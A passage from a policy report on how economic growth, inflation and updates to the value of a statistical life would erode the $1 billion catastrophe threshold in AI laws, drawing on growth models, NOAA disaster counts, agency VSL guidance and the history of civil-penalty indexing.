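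Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, model when AI would make economic growth accelerate without limit. In their simplest model, output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, including AI workers. Research spending improves technology, but further improvements get harder as technology advances. Growth accelerates without limit if λ/φ + β > 1, where λ/φ measures how well research effort keeps up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. λ/φ is estimated at about 0.32 for the US economy, so β must exceed about 0.68. This means that doubling all the machines and AI workers, with no new technology, would have to raise output by more than about 60 percent. This condition is not demanding if AI can replace people in every kind of work.

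A second calculation estimates how fast an economy could grow by building AI workers, without any new technology. The result depends on the cost of building a system that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu put this at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a rough estimate of the computing done by a human brain. At that cost, the economy would grow more than 30 percent a year if it saved and invested at least a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary rate of saving. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to save everything it produces under the formula, and explosive growth would not be possible until chips become cheaper.

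Both of these arguments assume full automation. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, models how the economy might get there. In the model, investment in chips and better algorithms increases the economy's effective computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and do each one more cheaply. Output rises, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI. Building computing capacity too quickly raises its cost, which slows this growth, and the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others.

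Economic frictions slow this growth but don't prevent it. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* includes a model run with three extra frictions, one of which is that displaced workers never find other tasks. In that run, world growth still reaches 12 percent a year once AI does 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation. Even at 12 percent real growth, with 2.5 percent inflation, the $1 billion harm threshold would fall to a quarter of its original share of the world economy in ten years.

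Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and also thinks stagnation is quite plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, but they warn against confidence in that estimate. These forecasts are for world output, and US output could grow faster or slower.

### Why growth might stay modest

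Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reaches a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by adding up savings task by task. He estimates that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI on tasks that make up about 4.6 percent of the economy, and that it will cut the cost of those tasks by an average of about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. With the extra investment that AI would attract, he expects GDP to end up about 1 percent higher than it otherwise would. The threshold's share after ten years would then be 63 percent instead of 64 percent.

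The weak point in Acemoglu's estimate is its inputs. The cost savings come from experiments with models available by early 2023, and the share of tasks comes from estimates made at about the same time. If later models can do several times as many tasks at a larger saving, the same method gives a much larger answer. The method also leaves out AI that speeds up research, the effect Davidson relies on most. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to how limited AI tools would affect the threshold, but a poor one to the effect of a general substitute for human workers.

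Most other forecasts of this kind are a little higher. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists forecast additions to yearly growth of 0.15 percentage points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.2 points from an International Monetary Fund paper and 0.4 to 1.3 points from the OECD. It also lists Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI could add 1.5 points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. If GDP growth rose by the same amount, real growth would be 3.5 percent and the threshold would keep 55 percent of its share after ten years. Even the optimistic forecasts in this group change the result by less than ten percentage points.

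Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018) that bottlenecks could hold growth down even if AI becomes very capable. Automation makes some goods and services cheap and plentiful, but people still need the things that have not become easier to produce, and those come to take up most of their spending. People with almost unlimited software would still have to wait for building permits, clinical trials and concrete. In the model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarize it, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a limited rate.

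How tight the bottleneck is depends on how many tasks are left and how badly the economy needs them. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the total increase in output when AI does everything except a fraction f of tasks:

increase in output = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can stand in for another. With ρ = −1, which is within the range they consider plausible, leaving a tenth of tasks to people raises output a hundredfold, while leaving half raises it only fourfold. A fourfold rise over twenty years is about 7 percent a year, which is fast by historical standards but far below explosive. Even a hundredfold rise is less than 30 percent a year if it takes more than about 18 years. The formula also overstates the rise, because it assumes that AI supplies unlimited effort on the tasks it has taken over.

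So the two camps disagree less about economics than about AI. They would mostly accept that a machine able to do every job at low cost would transform growth. They differ on how much work AI will actually take over, how quickly, and whether the remaining work includes things everyone needs. Davidson reports a survey of economic experts on growth to 2100, but it is weak evidence on this point because respondents were not asked about advanced AI and were shown growth data only for the twentieth century. Their mean forecast was 2.1 percent yearly growth per head, and all of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent.

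### What growth has done so far

US real GDP grew 2.1 percent in 2025, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve projected 2.3 percent for 2026, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). Both rates are below the 3.1 percent average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

Growth was stronger in the latest quarter. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, and nominal GDP at 6.2 percent. If nominal GDP kept growing at 6.2 percent a year, the threshold would lose half its share of GDP in 11 to 12 years. But growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent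 in the next quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

AI has clearly contributed to the recent strength, mainly through spending on it. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the upgrades to consumer spending and business investment mostly to AI. Econbrowser adds that much of the AI spending went on imported goods, which do not count toward US output, so its net contribution was smaller than it appears from the headline investment figures. This growth comes from building data centers. The models of explosive growth describe what happens when AI does most of the work, and a construction boom could begin and end without AI reaching that point.

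The data do count against the fastest timetable. GATE's default scenario had world output growing by 23 percent in 2027, as the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* notes with some disbelief, and nothing in the 2026 figures suggests a jump of that size next year. Epoch AI itself had warned in *Announcing GATE* that the default settings give some unrealistic predictions, partly because the model assumes that AI without a body can replace human labor in every task. A later takeoff remains possible, since a model in which growth speeds up near full automation predicts fairly ordinary growth until AI does much of the work.

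### Falling prices

The table uses 2.5 percent inflation at every rate of growth. That assumption may be wrong, because if AI makes things cheaper to produce, their prices may also fall.

Suppose AI raises real growth to 10 percent a year while prices fall by 5 percent a year. Nominal GDP then grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, or 4.5 percent a year, about the same as in the ordinary case. After ten years, $1 billion still has 64 percent of its starting share of the economy, but it buys what $1.67 billion bought at the start. An incident would therefore have to cause more destruction to qualify under the laws. A clause tied to the CPI would correct for this by cutting the threshold to about $599 million, if its drafters had allowed the figure to fall.

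A general fall in prices on that scale is unlikely, because the Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation and would cut interest rates to prevent it. But the Fed can influence only the average price level, not the price of each thing. If AI made software and design work very cheap while average prices kept rising, the prices of land, copper and skilled manual work would have to rise faster than the average. In real terms, the threshold would then shrink quickly for an attack that destroyed buildings and could even grow for one that destroyed software. GATE does not model prices, so any figure for nominal GDP based on it needs a separate guess about inflation.

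So far the AI boom has coincided with rising prices. The price index for personal consumption, a broad measure, was 3.8 percent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Khaleej Times describes strong domestic demand as a cause of the inflation, and AI investment is part of that demand. AI may make production cheaper later, but for now inflation and growth shift the effect of a fixed dollar line in the same direction.

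Price measurement also affects how fast the economy appears to grow. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put real growth for the third quarter at 3.4 percent, 0.9 points below the later figure. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to Rio Times. When statisticians decide that software costs less than they thought, the same spending counts as more software. The same revision raised nominal growth by only 0.6 points. The share calculation uses nominal GDP, so this problem affects it less than any comparison that depends on real growth. That matters if AI improves too fast for anyone to measure how much the price of a unit of it has fallen.

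### How much property one incident can reach

The value of the property an attack could destroy need not grow at the same rate as GDP, which measures what a country produces in a year. An economy could double its output by selling AI medical advice and legal work without adding much property that an attack could destroy. It could also add a lot of expensive equipment, which seems closer to what is happening now, with equipment spending growing at more than 20 percent a year.

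The threshold is also easier to reach when property is concentrated. If a data center cost $10 billion, an attack that ruined a tenth of it would reach the threshold even if nobody were hurt. If the same $10 billion were spread over a thousand small offices, it would be much harder to do that much damage in a single incident, as the laws require. But a richer society can also afford more backups, spare transformers and separate networks. These reduce what one attack can destroy, and GDP doesn't measure that reduction.

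Intangible property such as software and data, which the laws also count, is even harder to value. Its value may grow quickly in an economy built on AI, but it can also vanish when a competitor releases something better. A thief who copies a company's trade secrets leaves the company with the originals, and the laws do not specify whether the lost advantage is a "loss of property" or how to price it. If courts read the phrase broadly, losses of intangible property could push incidents over the threshold faster than GDP growth would.

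### Evidence from billion-dollar disasters

We have no series of AI catastrophes to test these effects on, but we do have a long record of weather disasters with the same dollar threshold. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) counted US weather disasters that did at least $1 billion of damage. It adjusted the costs for inflation using the CPI, so a storm that did $400 million of damage in 1985 qualifies, because that is more than $1 billion at recent prices. The count therefore shows what happens when a threshold rises with inflation but not with growth.

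NOAA found 403 such disasters between 1980 and 2024, costing more than $2.9 trillion in total. There were about 3 a year in the 1980s and 23 a year from 2020 to 2024. NOAA attributed the rise to more property in at-risk areas, how easily that property is damaged, and climate change, which makes some kinds of extreme weather more frequent. The count alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

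Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has studied disaster losses since the 1990s, criticized the count in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"* (2024). He argued that NOAA did not publish enough of its methods and sources for others to check the figures, and that a count which ignores growth in exposed property cannot serve as evidence of a changing climate.

His alternative is normalization, which estimates what a past storm would cost if it struck today. Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues (2018), including Pielke, did this for hurricanes that hit the continental United States from 1900 to 2017. They multiplied each storm's original cost by the rise in prices, the rise in real wealth per person and the population growth of the counties it struck. A second version used growth in the number of homes instead of population. Neither version showed a significant upward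 trend in normalized costs.

The Miami hurricane of 1926 shows how much the choice of method changes a damage estimate. The storm did about $105 million of damage at the time. Correcting for the CPI alone raises that to about $1.5 billion in 2018 prices. Also accounting for Miami's growth raises it to about $236 billion, because the same storm would now hit a very large city instead of a small one.

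Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019) criticized this approach and instead converted each storm's loss into an "area of total destruction", the area that would have to be completely destroyed, given the region's wealth, to produce that loss. By this measure, the most damaging hurricanes have become much more frequent over the past century. Pielke has replied that their loss data combine two series compiled in different ways. He also argues that normalized losses should not be rising, because hurricanes making landfall have not become more frequent or intense.

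Both sides of this dispute correct for wealth and disagree only about what remains afterward. The correction matters for the AI laws because more property in the path of a storm pushes more storms over a CPI-adjusted threshold, even if the weather stays the same. The effect could be stronger for AI incidents, since attackers, unlike hurricanes, can seek out wealthier targets. But the hurricane figures do not carry over to AI, because much of the growth in hurricane losses comes from people moving to the coast, and there is no reason to assume that property will come within reach of AI systems at a similar rate.

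NOAA stopped updating the database in May 2025 and archived the records through 2024. Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, revived it that October with the scientist who had run it at NOAA, and counted 23 disasters for 2025. Anyone tying a legal threshold to such a statistic would have to consider that an agency can stop updating it.

### Two readings of a shrinking share

Whether the threshold's shrinking share of GDP is a defect in the law depends on what the $1 billion is meant to capture.

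A fixed dollar line can be read as standing for an amount of destruction. A ruined power station is the same loss in a rich country as in a poor one, and it takes as much steel and labor to rebuild. On this reading, the threshold needs adjusting only for changes in prices. If growth causes more incidents to cross the adjusted threshold, it is because they destroy more. A storm that flattens 4,000 houses where it would once have flattened 2,000 has done twice the damage, and there is no reason to raise the threshold to offset the increase.

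On the other reading, the $1 billion represents a level of harm to society, and a richer society can absorb a larger loss. It has more savings, insurance and builders, and an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. The same material loss then does less harm, and a threshold that rises only with prices will gradually label as catastrophes events that the country can absorb. The threshold should therefore grow with GDP, or something close to it.

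The second reading is hard to reconcile with the casualty threshold. Fifty people also become a smaller share of a growing population, but hardly anyone would call fifty deaths a smaller harm because the population had grown. A defender can fairly answer that wealth can replace property but not people. However, that answer works only for society as a whole. If most of the growth went to people elsewhere, the owners of a destroyed hospital and the town that depended on it may be no better off than before.

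At ordinary growth rates, a legislature hardly needs to choose between the two readings. After ten years the first gives a threshold of $1.28 billion and the second gives $1.56 billion, and no forecast of an attack's damage is precise enough for that gap to matter much. At 30 percent annual growth, the second gives $17.6 billion. An attack that destroyed $15 billion of property, or nearly $12 billion at today's prices, would then not count as catastrophic if it hurt 50 people or fewer. Because the economy would be almost fourteen times as large in real terms, that loss would be about the same share of it as $850 million is now.

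## How do agencies update the value of a statistical life, and when would it pass the ratio in AI law?

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, and the Department of Health and Human Services values it at $14.0 million. Both figures are below the AI laws' implied ratio of $20 million per casualty, but they rise with prices and earnings, while the ratio is fixed. If they keep rising at the pace of the past thirteen years, they will reach $20 million around 2035. Fast growth from AI could bring that date forward to before 2030, but only if it raises ordinary workers' wages, which both departments use to measure income.

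### The updating formula

A VSL is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. In an example from DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), a woman who would pay $1,000 to cut her yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 has a VSL of $10 million. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them. Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare more and less dangerous jobs, try to correct for other differences between them, and estimate how much extra employers have to pay for the riskier ones.

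Nobody repeats such studies every year, so DOT updates the result by formula:

VSL_T = VSL_0 × (P_T / P_0) × (I_T / I_0)^ε

The subscript 0 marks the base year and T the year of the update. P is a price index, I is real income, and ε is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by one percent. If real income doubles, the VSL doubles with an elasticity of 1 and rises by 41 percent with an elasticity of 0.5.

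For P, DOT uses the CPI. For I, it uses median usual weekly earnings after inflation, which is what a worker in the middle of the pay distribution earns. Its elasticity is 1.0. The base value is $9.14 million for 2012, the average from nine wage studies. Between 2012 and 2015 prices rose by 3.23 percent and real median earnings by 1.79 percent, so the value for 2015 was:

$9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179 = $9.60 million

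The current list, in DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), runs from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, a rise of 56 percent, or about 3.5 percent a year. The CPI rose by about 40 percent over the same period, so most of the increase so far came from inflation. The rest came from real earnings, which added about 11 percent after inflation, or 0.8 percent a year.

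HHS follows almost the same procedure. HHS (2021) tells its analysts to update the VSL every year for inflation and real income. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, uses the CPI for all urban consumers for prices and the same median weekly series as DOT for earnings. The elasticity is again 1.0. HHS starts from a different value, however, using $9.0 million for 2013 from a literature review it commissioned. The two adjustments bring that to $14.0 million for 2025.

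HHS also projects the VSL forward to value lives that rules will save in later years. It assumes that real earnings will grow by 1.117 percent a year, the Congressional Budget Office's long-term projection for earnings per worker. That gives a VSL of $14.1 million for 2026 and $15.6 million for 2035, both in 2025 dollars.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adjusts its central estimate of the value of a statistical life only for inflation. In the mortality risk appendix to its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, which is the $4.8 million (in 1990 dollars) from its earlier guidelines adjusted by the CPI. That figure is based on 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. EPA acknowledges that these studies may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes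 to risk.

| Agency | Central value | Price adjustment | Income adjustment to date | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | $14.2 million (2025) | CPI | median weekly earnings | 1.0 |
| HHS | $14.0 million (2025) | CPI | median weekly earnings | 1.0 |
| EPA | $10.7 million (2022) | CPI | none | 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0, for future years only |

DOT's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, so EPA's was about 14 percent lower. EPA does let analysts raise its figure for income growth when a rule will prevent deaths in future years, using the three elasticities in the table. With the lowest elasticity, the VSL barely rises with income.

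### How much the VSL rises with income

The elasticity is the least certain number in the formula. DOT used 0.55 until 2013, based on a 2003 literature review by Viscusi and Aldy. It then moved to 1.0 because newer research gave much higher estimates. The elasticity was 1.44 overall in one study of American workers, falling from 2.24 at low incomes to 1.23 at high ones, and between 1.5 and 1.6 in another study. DOT judged the literature unsettled and chose a figure between the old and new estimates.

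Later estimates are closer to DOT's old number. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates of the VSL from 68 labor-market studies. They regressed the logarithm of the VSL on the logarithm of income, with a separate constant for each study so that differences in method between studies would not be mistaken for effects of income. They estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and just above 1.0 for other countries. They attribute much of the gap to income, since the elasticity is larger in poorer populations.

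One reason to distrust high estimates is that researchers rarely publish a VSL that is negative or close to zero, even though chance should produce some. Viscusi and Masterman correct for this by adding each estimate's standard error to the regression. They also cite an earlier analysis that made a similar correction and found elasticities of only 0.20 to 0.38.

There is also reason to distrust the low estimates for this purpose. Many studies compare richer and poorer workers at about the same time, but the updating formula requires an estimate of how a whole population's VSL changes as the population grows richer over decades. DOT says it is hard to be confident that the two relationships are the same. Costa and Kahn (2004), the source of the estimate of about 1.5, did follow American workers' incomes over time, from 1940 to 1980. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is one study of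 a period that ended more than forty years ago.

The choice of elasticity has made little difference so far because real earnings have grown slowly. With an elasticity of 0.6, DOT's value for 2025 would be about $13.6 million instead of $14.2 million. But if real incomes grew 10 percent a year for ten years, the VSL in 2025 dollars would be about $25 million with an elasticity of 0.6, $37 million with 1.0 and $59 million with 1.5.

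### Guidance, lapses and new research

No statute requires agencies to update the value of a statistical life (VSL) each year. Executive orders direct agencies to weigh costs and benefits, and Circular A-4, a guidance document from the White House budget office, explains how. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* traces presidential support for the VSL through both parties back to Jimmy Carter. A president can still revoke an executive order, and an agency can rewrite its own guidance without asking Congress.

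Agencies have also gone years without updating the value. DOT set it at $2.5 million in January 1993, with a rule for adjusting it for inflation. DOT adjusted it to $3.0 million in January 2002 and didn't change it again for six years. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) then described the figure as "seriously out of date", and DOT replaced it with $5.8 million.

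DOT then updated the value annually, as Trottenberg and Rivkin describe in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, and in 2013 it said it would continue to do so. But there seems to have been a second gap before 2021, when the value rose to $11.6 million. The Institute for Safer Trucking, a campaign group, wrote in its *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life* that DOT had not raised the value for several years. DOT now tells analysts to apply the formula themselves and issues new guidance documents only when the method changes, which should make a lapse less likely.

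Missing an update does less harm to a formula than to a dollar figure in a statute. DOT calculates each update from its 2012 base, so if it skips four years, the next update fully makes up for them. Rules written in the meantime still use the old value.

The 2008 increase is harder to reconcile with treating the VSL as an index. Prices rose by about 43 percent between 1993 and 2007, so inflation alone would have raised the figure from $2.5 million to about $3.6 million. DOT instead took its $5.8 million from five newer studies, four of which reviewed many earlier ones. DOT changed its evidence again in 2013, after an expert panel advised it to rely only on recent wage studies that used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a complete federal count of deaths at work. The nine usable studies averaged $9.14 million, and today's figure is derived from that average.

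If DOT had adjusted its 1993 figure only for prices, it would be about $5.6 million today instead of $14.2 million. Growing at 3.5 percent a year from there, it would not reach $20 million until the 2060s. Much of the VSL's rise toward the AI ratio therefore came from economists changing their minds about the evidence, which no index would have captured. Another revision could lower the VSL, but one as large as the 2008 revision, which nearly doubled it, would immediately raise today's value well past $20 million.

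### EPA's change in January 2026

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine-particle (PM2.5) pollution. It made this change with *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines and Stationary Gas* (2026), a rule on emissions from new gas turbines. In the rule's economic analysis (EPA, 2026), the agency wrote that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" but will keep counting emissions until it is "confident enough in the modeling" to resume.

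EPA argues that earlier analyses gave a single dollar figure where the science supported only a range, and that using a national average benefit per ton of pollution made this false precision worse. A ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert, and its effect depends on the local weather and chemistry. EPA also doubts the estimates of harm where the air already meets federal standards. Its list of uncertainties includes how deaths are valued and how income grows, both of which enter the VSL formula, but most of its argument concerns the earlier steps of estimating exposure from emissions and illness from exposure.

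The change therefore stops EPA from using the VSL for these two pollutants, without setting a new value or declaring the old one wrong. The turbine analysis still gives the industry's net savings in dollars, $34 million to $87 million from 2025 to 2032 at a 3 percent discount rate, but it gives the pollution in tons. When EPA proposed a rule for turbines in 2024, it estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule sets different limits, so its benefits could be much smaller, but EPA gives no comparable figure.

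Resources for the Future, a research institute whose economists have long worked on such estimates, responds that EPA should handle uncertainty by reporting ranges and probabilities, as it had done for decades with outside review, rather than by leaving the benefits out. It adds that EPA keeps its cost estimates although those are uncertain too. The second point is hard to answer, because if doubt about a number were enough to exclude it, the analysis should have excluded some of the costs as well.

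Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that EPA has since also left out the health effects in weaker standards for waste incinerators and in a proposal to relax limits on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen released by plants that sterilize medical and other products.

The courts may not stop any of this. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in an interview reproduced by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that EPA must consider benefits as well as costs but has no enforceable duty to do it in a particular way. An agency can therefore leave an up-to-date VSL out of a decision without changing the number. The $1 billion figure in the AI laws, by contrast, goes out of date, but no agency can decide to stop applying it.

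### When the VSL would reach $20 million

At DOT's 2025 value, fifty expected deaths come to $710 million, which is still well short of the $1 billion the AI laws set beside fifty casualties. The time until the two are equal is:

t = ln(20 / 14.2) / ln(1 + yearly growth of the VSL)

At 3.5 percent a year, the value would reach $20 million in ten years, in 2035. HHS's figures give the same date. HHS projects a value of $15.6 million for 2035 in 2025 dollars, which ten years of 2.5 percent inflation would raise to $20.0 million. EPA's method, which adjusts only for prices, gives a later date. Its $10.7 million is worth about $11.8 million in 2025 dollars, and at 2.5 percent inflation it would pass $20 million in about 2047.

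The RAISE Act's first ratio, $10 million per casualty, was already below the VSL when Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025. DOT's VSL had been above $10 million since its figure for 2017.

Indexing the $1 billion threshold to the CPI would remove inflation from the comparison, because both figures would then rise with prices. Only real income growth would still bring them together, and the time until they meet would be:

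t = ln(20 / 14.2) / (ε × ln(1 + real income growth))

The table gives the number of years from 2025. The column for the unindexed threshold assumes 2.5 percent inflation and an elasticity of 1.0.

| Yearly growth in real incomes | Fixed threshold | CPI-indexed, elasticity 0.6 | CPI-indexed, elasticity 1.0 | CPI-indexed, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 57 | 34 | 23 |
| 2% | 7.7 | 29 | 17 | 12 |
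| 10% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

If the threshold were indexed to the CPI, the VSL would pass the ratio more than 24 years later at 1 percent growth and about nine months later at 10 percent growth. If the VSL rose only with prices, as EPA's central figure does, it would never catch up to an indexed threshold.

A VSL puts a dollar value on small risks of death, and DOT warns that the same value does not hold for much larger risks. If the VSL passed the ratio in AI law, that would therefore show that two official figures had diverged, not that the AI laws contained an error.

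The date is also much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, so nobody should write 2035 into a law. Both departments ask analysts to repeat their calculations with a low and a high VSL. HHS's high estimate for 2025 is $21.3 million, already above $20 million. DOT's high estimate, $13.4 million in 2015 dollars, comes to about $19.8 million if it has grown in step with the central value. HHS's low estimate is $6.5 million, which would not reach $20 million until the mid-2050s.

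The comparison so far treats all fifty casualties as deaths, and counting some as injuries makes the date even later. DOT values an injury at a fraction of a VSL that depends on its severity: 0.105 for an injury rated serious on its medical scale, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. With these fractions, the earlier mix of 10 deaths and 40 serious injuries equals 10 + 40 × 0.105 = 14.2 deaths, so $1 billion corresponds to about $70 million per death. Growing at 3.5 percent a year, the VSL would reach that value in about 2072. If all 40 injuries were critical, the date would be about 2047. The AI laws don't define "serious injury", so there is no single right date, but 2035 is the earliest possible if the VSL starts at DOT's central value and grows at its past pace.

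### Why the VSL could outgrow income

With an elasticity of 1.0, the updating formula raises the VSL in proportion to income. Economic theory gives a reason to expect the VSL to grow faster than that. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that Americans spend a growing share of their income on health because people tire of extra consumption within a year but not of extra years. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, but an extra year of life with three cars is worth more than a year with only one.

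In their model, a person who consumes c in a year gets a satisfaction, or utility, of:

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The constant b stands for the worth of being alive apart from what one consumes. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. To express the value of a year of life in dollars, one divides the utility of the year by the utility of one more dollar, u′(c) = c^(−γ):

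value of a year of life = u(c) / u′(c) = b × c^γ − c / (γ−1)

Dividing by c expresses this value as a multiple of yearly consumption, b × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1). If γ is greater than 1 and b is positive, that multiple grows as people get richer, so the value of life rises faster than consumption.

If γ = 2, a common choice, and a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, then the multiple b × c − 1 is 5, so b × c = 6. If consumption doubles, b × c becomes 12 and the multiple becomes 11. The value of the year rises from 5 to 22 times the original annual consumption, a 4.4-fold increase. The elasticity over that doubling is a little over 2.

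The same mechanism shifts spending toward health care. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* projects that health care would take more than 30 percent of US spending by the middle of this century if the country spent what its people would want.

These predictions do not fit the American wage data well. The elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 that Viscusi and Masterman estimate would require a γ below 1 in this model, which many economists would consider low. Either people's attitudes differ from those the model assumes, or comparisons between workers understate what happens when everyone grows richer. Workers who take dangerous jobs may know little about the danger or have few other offers, and we can learn little from either problem about how a whole society's priorities change over fifty years. The theory makes an elasticity above 1 plausible, but DOT was probably right not to adopt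 one on theory alone.

Tying the AI threshold to nominal output per head might not solve the problem if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, and with incomes growing as fast as output, the VSL and the threshold would rise together and never cross. With an elasticity of 1.5 and real growth of 10 percent a year, they would cross after about seven years.

All of these calculations apply the formula beyond its evidence. Economists have estimated elasticities from incomes people actually earn, so no study can show what people would pay for safety after ten years of 30 percent growth.

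### Growth that never reaches the pay packet

DOT and HHS measure income by median earnings, which works as long as wages and the economy grow together. AI could make the economy grow faster than wages, because if machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners through profits, rents and rising share prices. GDP could then grow by 10 percent a year while the median worker's pay grew by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.0, the crossing with a CPI-indexed threshold would be 34 years away, the same as without AI, whereas it would be less than four years away if median pay grew as fast as GDP.

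DOT left out non-wage income because it judged such income insignificant for the average person its rules affect. It chose the median over the mean because a few very high salaries pull up the mean without making the typical traveler any richer. Both choices were sensible for the American economy of 2013.

They would still be right if a small number of owners took most of the gains from AI. The VSL measures what the people at risk would pay for safety, and people whose incomes have not changed would presumably pay about what they do now. A VSL that grew slowly in a fast-growing economy would then be accurate, because most people would have gained little from the growth.

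The index understates VSL when ordinary people receive gains from capital outside their wages. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and begins to receive another $60,000 a year from a pension fund invested in AI companies, or from a public dividend funded by a tax on those companies. Her income doubles, so with an elasticity of 1.0 her VSL should also double, from $14.2 million to $28.4 million in 2025 dollars. DOT's formula would leave it at $14.2 million because her wage is the same. Hall and Jones's model avoids this error because it depends on what people consume, regardless of where the money comes from.

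In the 1960s and 1970s, agencies valued a life by the earnings the person would lose by dying. They dropped this method because families do not value each other mainly for their pay. The modern VSL is based on willingness to pay, but the formula for its yearly update still depends on earnings. In an economy where few people worked for a living, earnings would be an odd basis for deciding how much more people's safety was worth.

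Median earnings can also rise while people get poorer, because the series covers only those who have jobs. This probably explains why DOT's VSL rose by 6.4 percent from 2019 to 2020, from $10.9 million to $11.6 million, while prices rose by only about 1.2 percent. The pandemic had put many low-paid people out of work, which raised the median among those still employed. In 2021, as many of them returned to work, the VSL rose by only 1.7 percent while prices rose by 4.7 percent. If AI displaced low-paid workers first, and they found no other jobs, the same effect could raise the VSL for years without anyone being better off.

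HHS also measures earnings growth inconsistently. It uses median earnings to update its estimates to 2025, but it projects later values from growth in earnings per worker, which is an average. If AI greatly raised the pay of a few specialists, the projected VSL would rise with the average, and HHS would have to revise it downward each year as the median figures came in. Using median household income after taxes and benefits would avoid most of these problems. That measure would count dividends and public payments, include people without jobs, and not rise with gains confined to the very rich.

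## How have other laws kept their dollar amounts current, or failed to?

Congress ties federal fines and the payments owed after a nuclear accident to consumer prices, and it ties merger-notification thresholds to national output. But banks still report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972, and nuclear regulators still use a damage threshold from 1968. Indexing has mostly worked where Congress adopted it, although federal fines missed their 2026 adjustment because one month of price data did not exist. Congress or the responsible agency usually took more than twenty years to change figures that had no index.

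### Federal civil penalties

A civil penalty is a fine that an agency can impose, or seek in court, without a criminal prosecution. In 1996, Congress required agencies to adjust their penalties for inflation, but its formula was flawed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Civil Penalties* (2003) that by June 2002, 16 of the 80 agencies covered had not made their first adjustment, and another 19 had missed later ones.

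Penalties fell behind inflation even when agencies followed the formula. It limited the first adjustment to 10 percent, including for penalties that were decades old, and no later adjustment could make up the rest. For a penalty between $1,000 and $10,000, agencies also had to round the increase to the nearest $1,000, so a $1,100 penalty could not rise until inflation justified an increase of $500, or 45 percent. GAO estimated that this could take 15 years or more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*, the law also exempted 238 penalties, including those for violations of workplace safety law.

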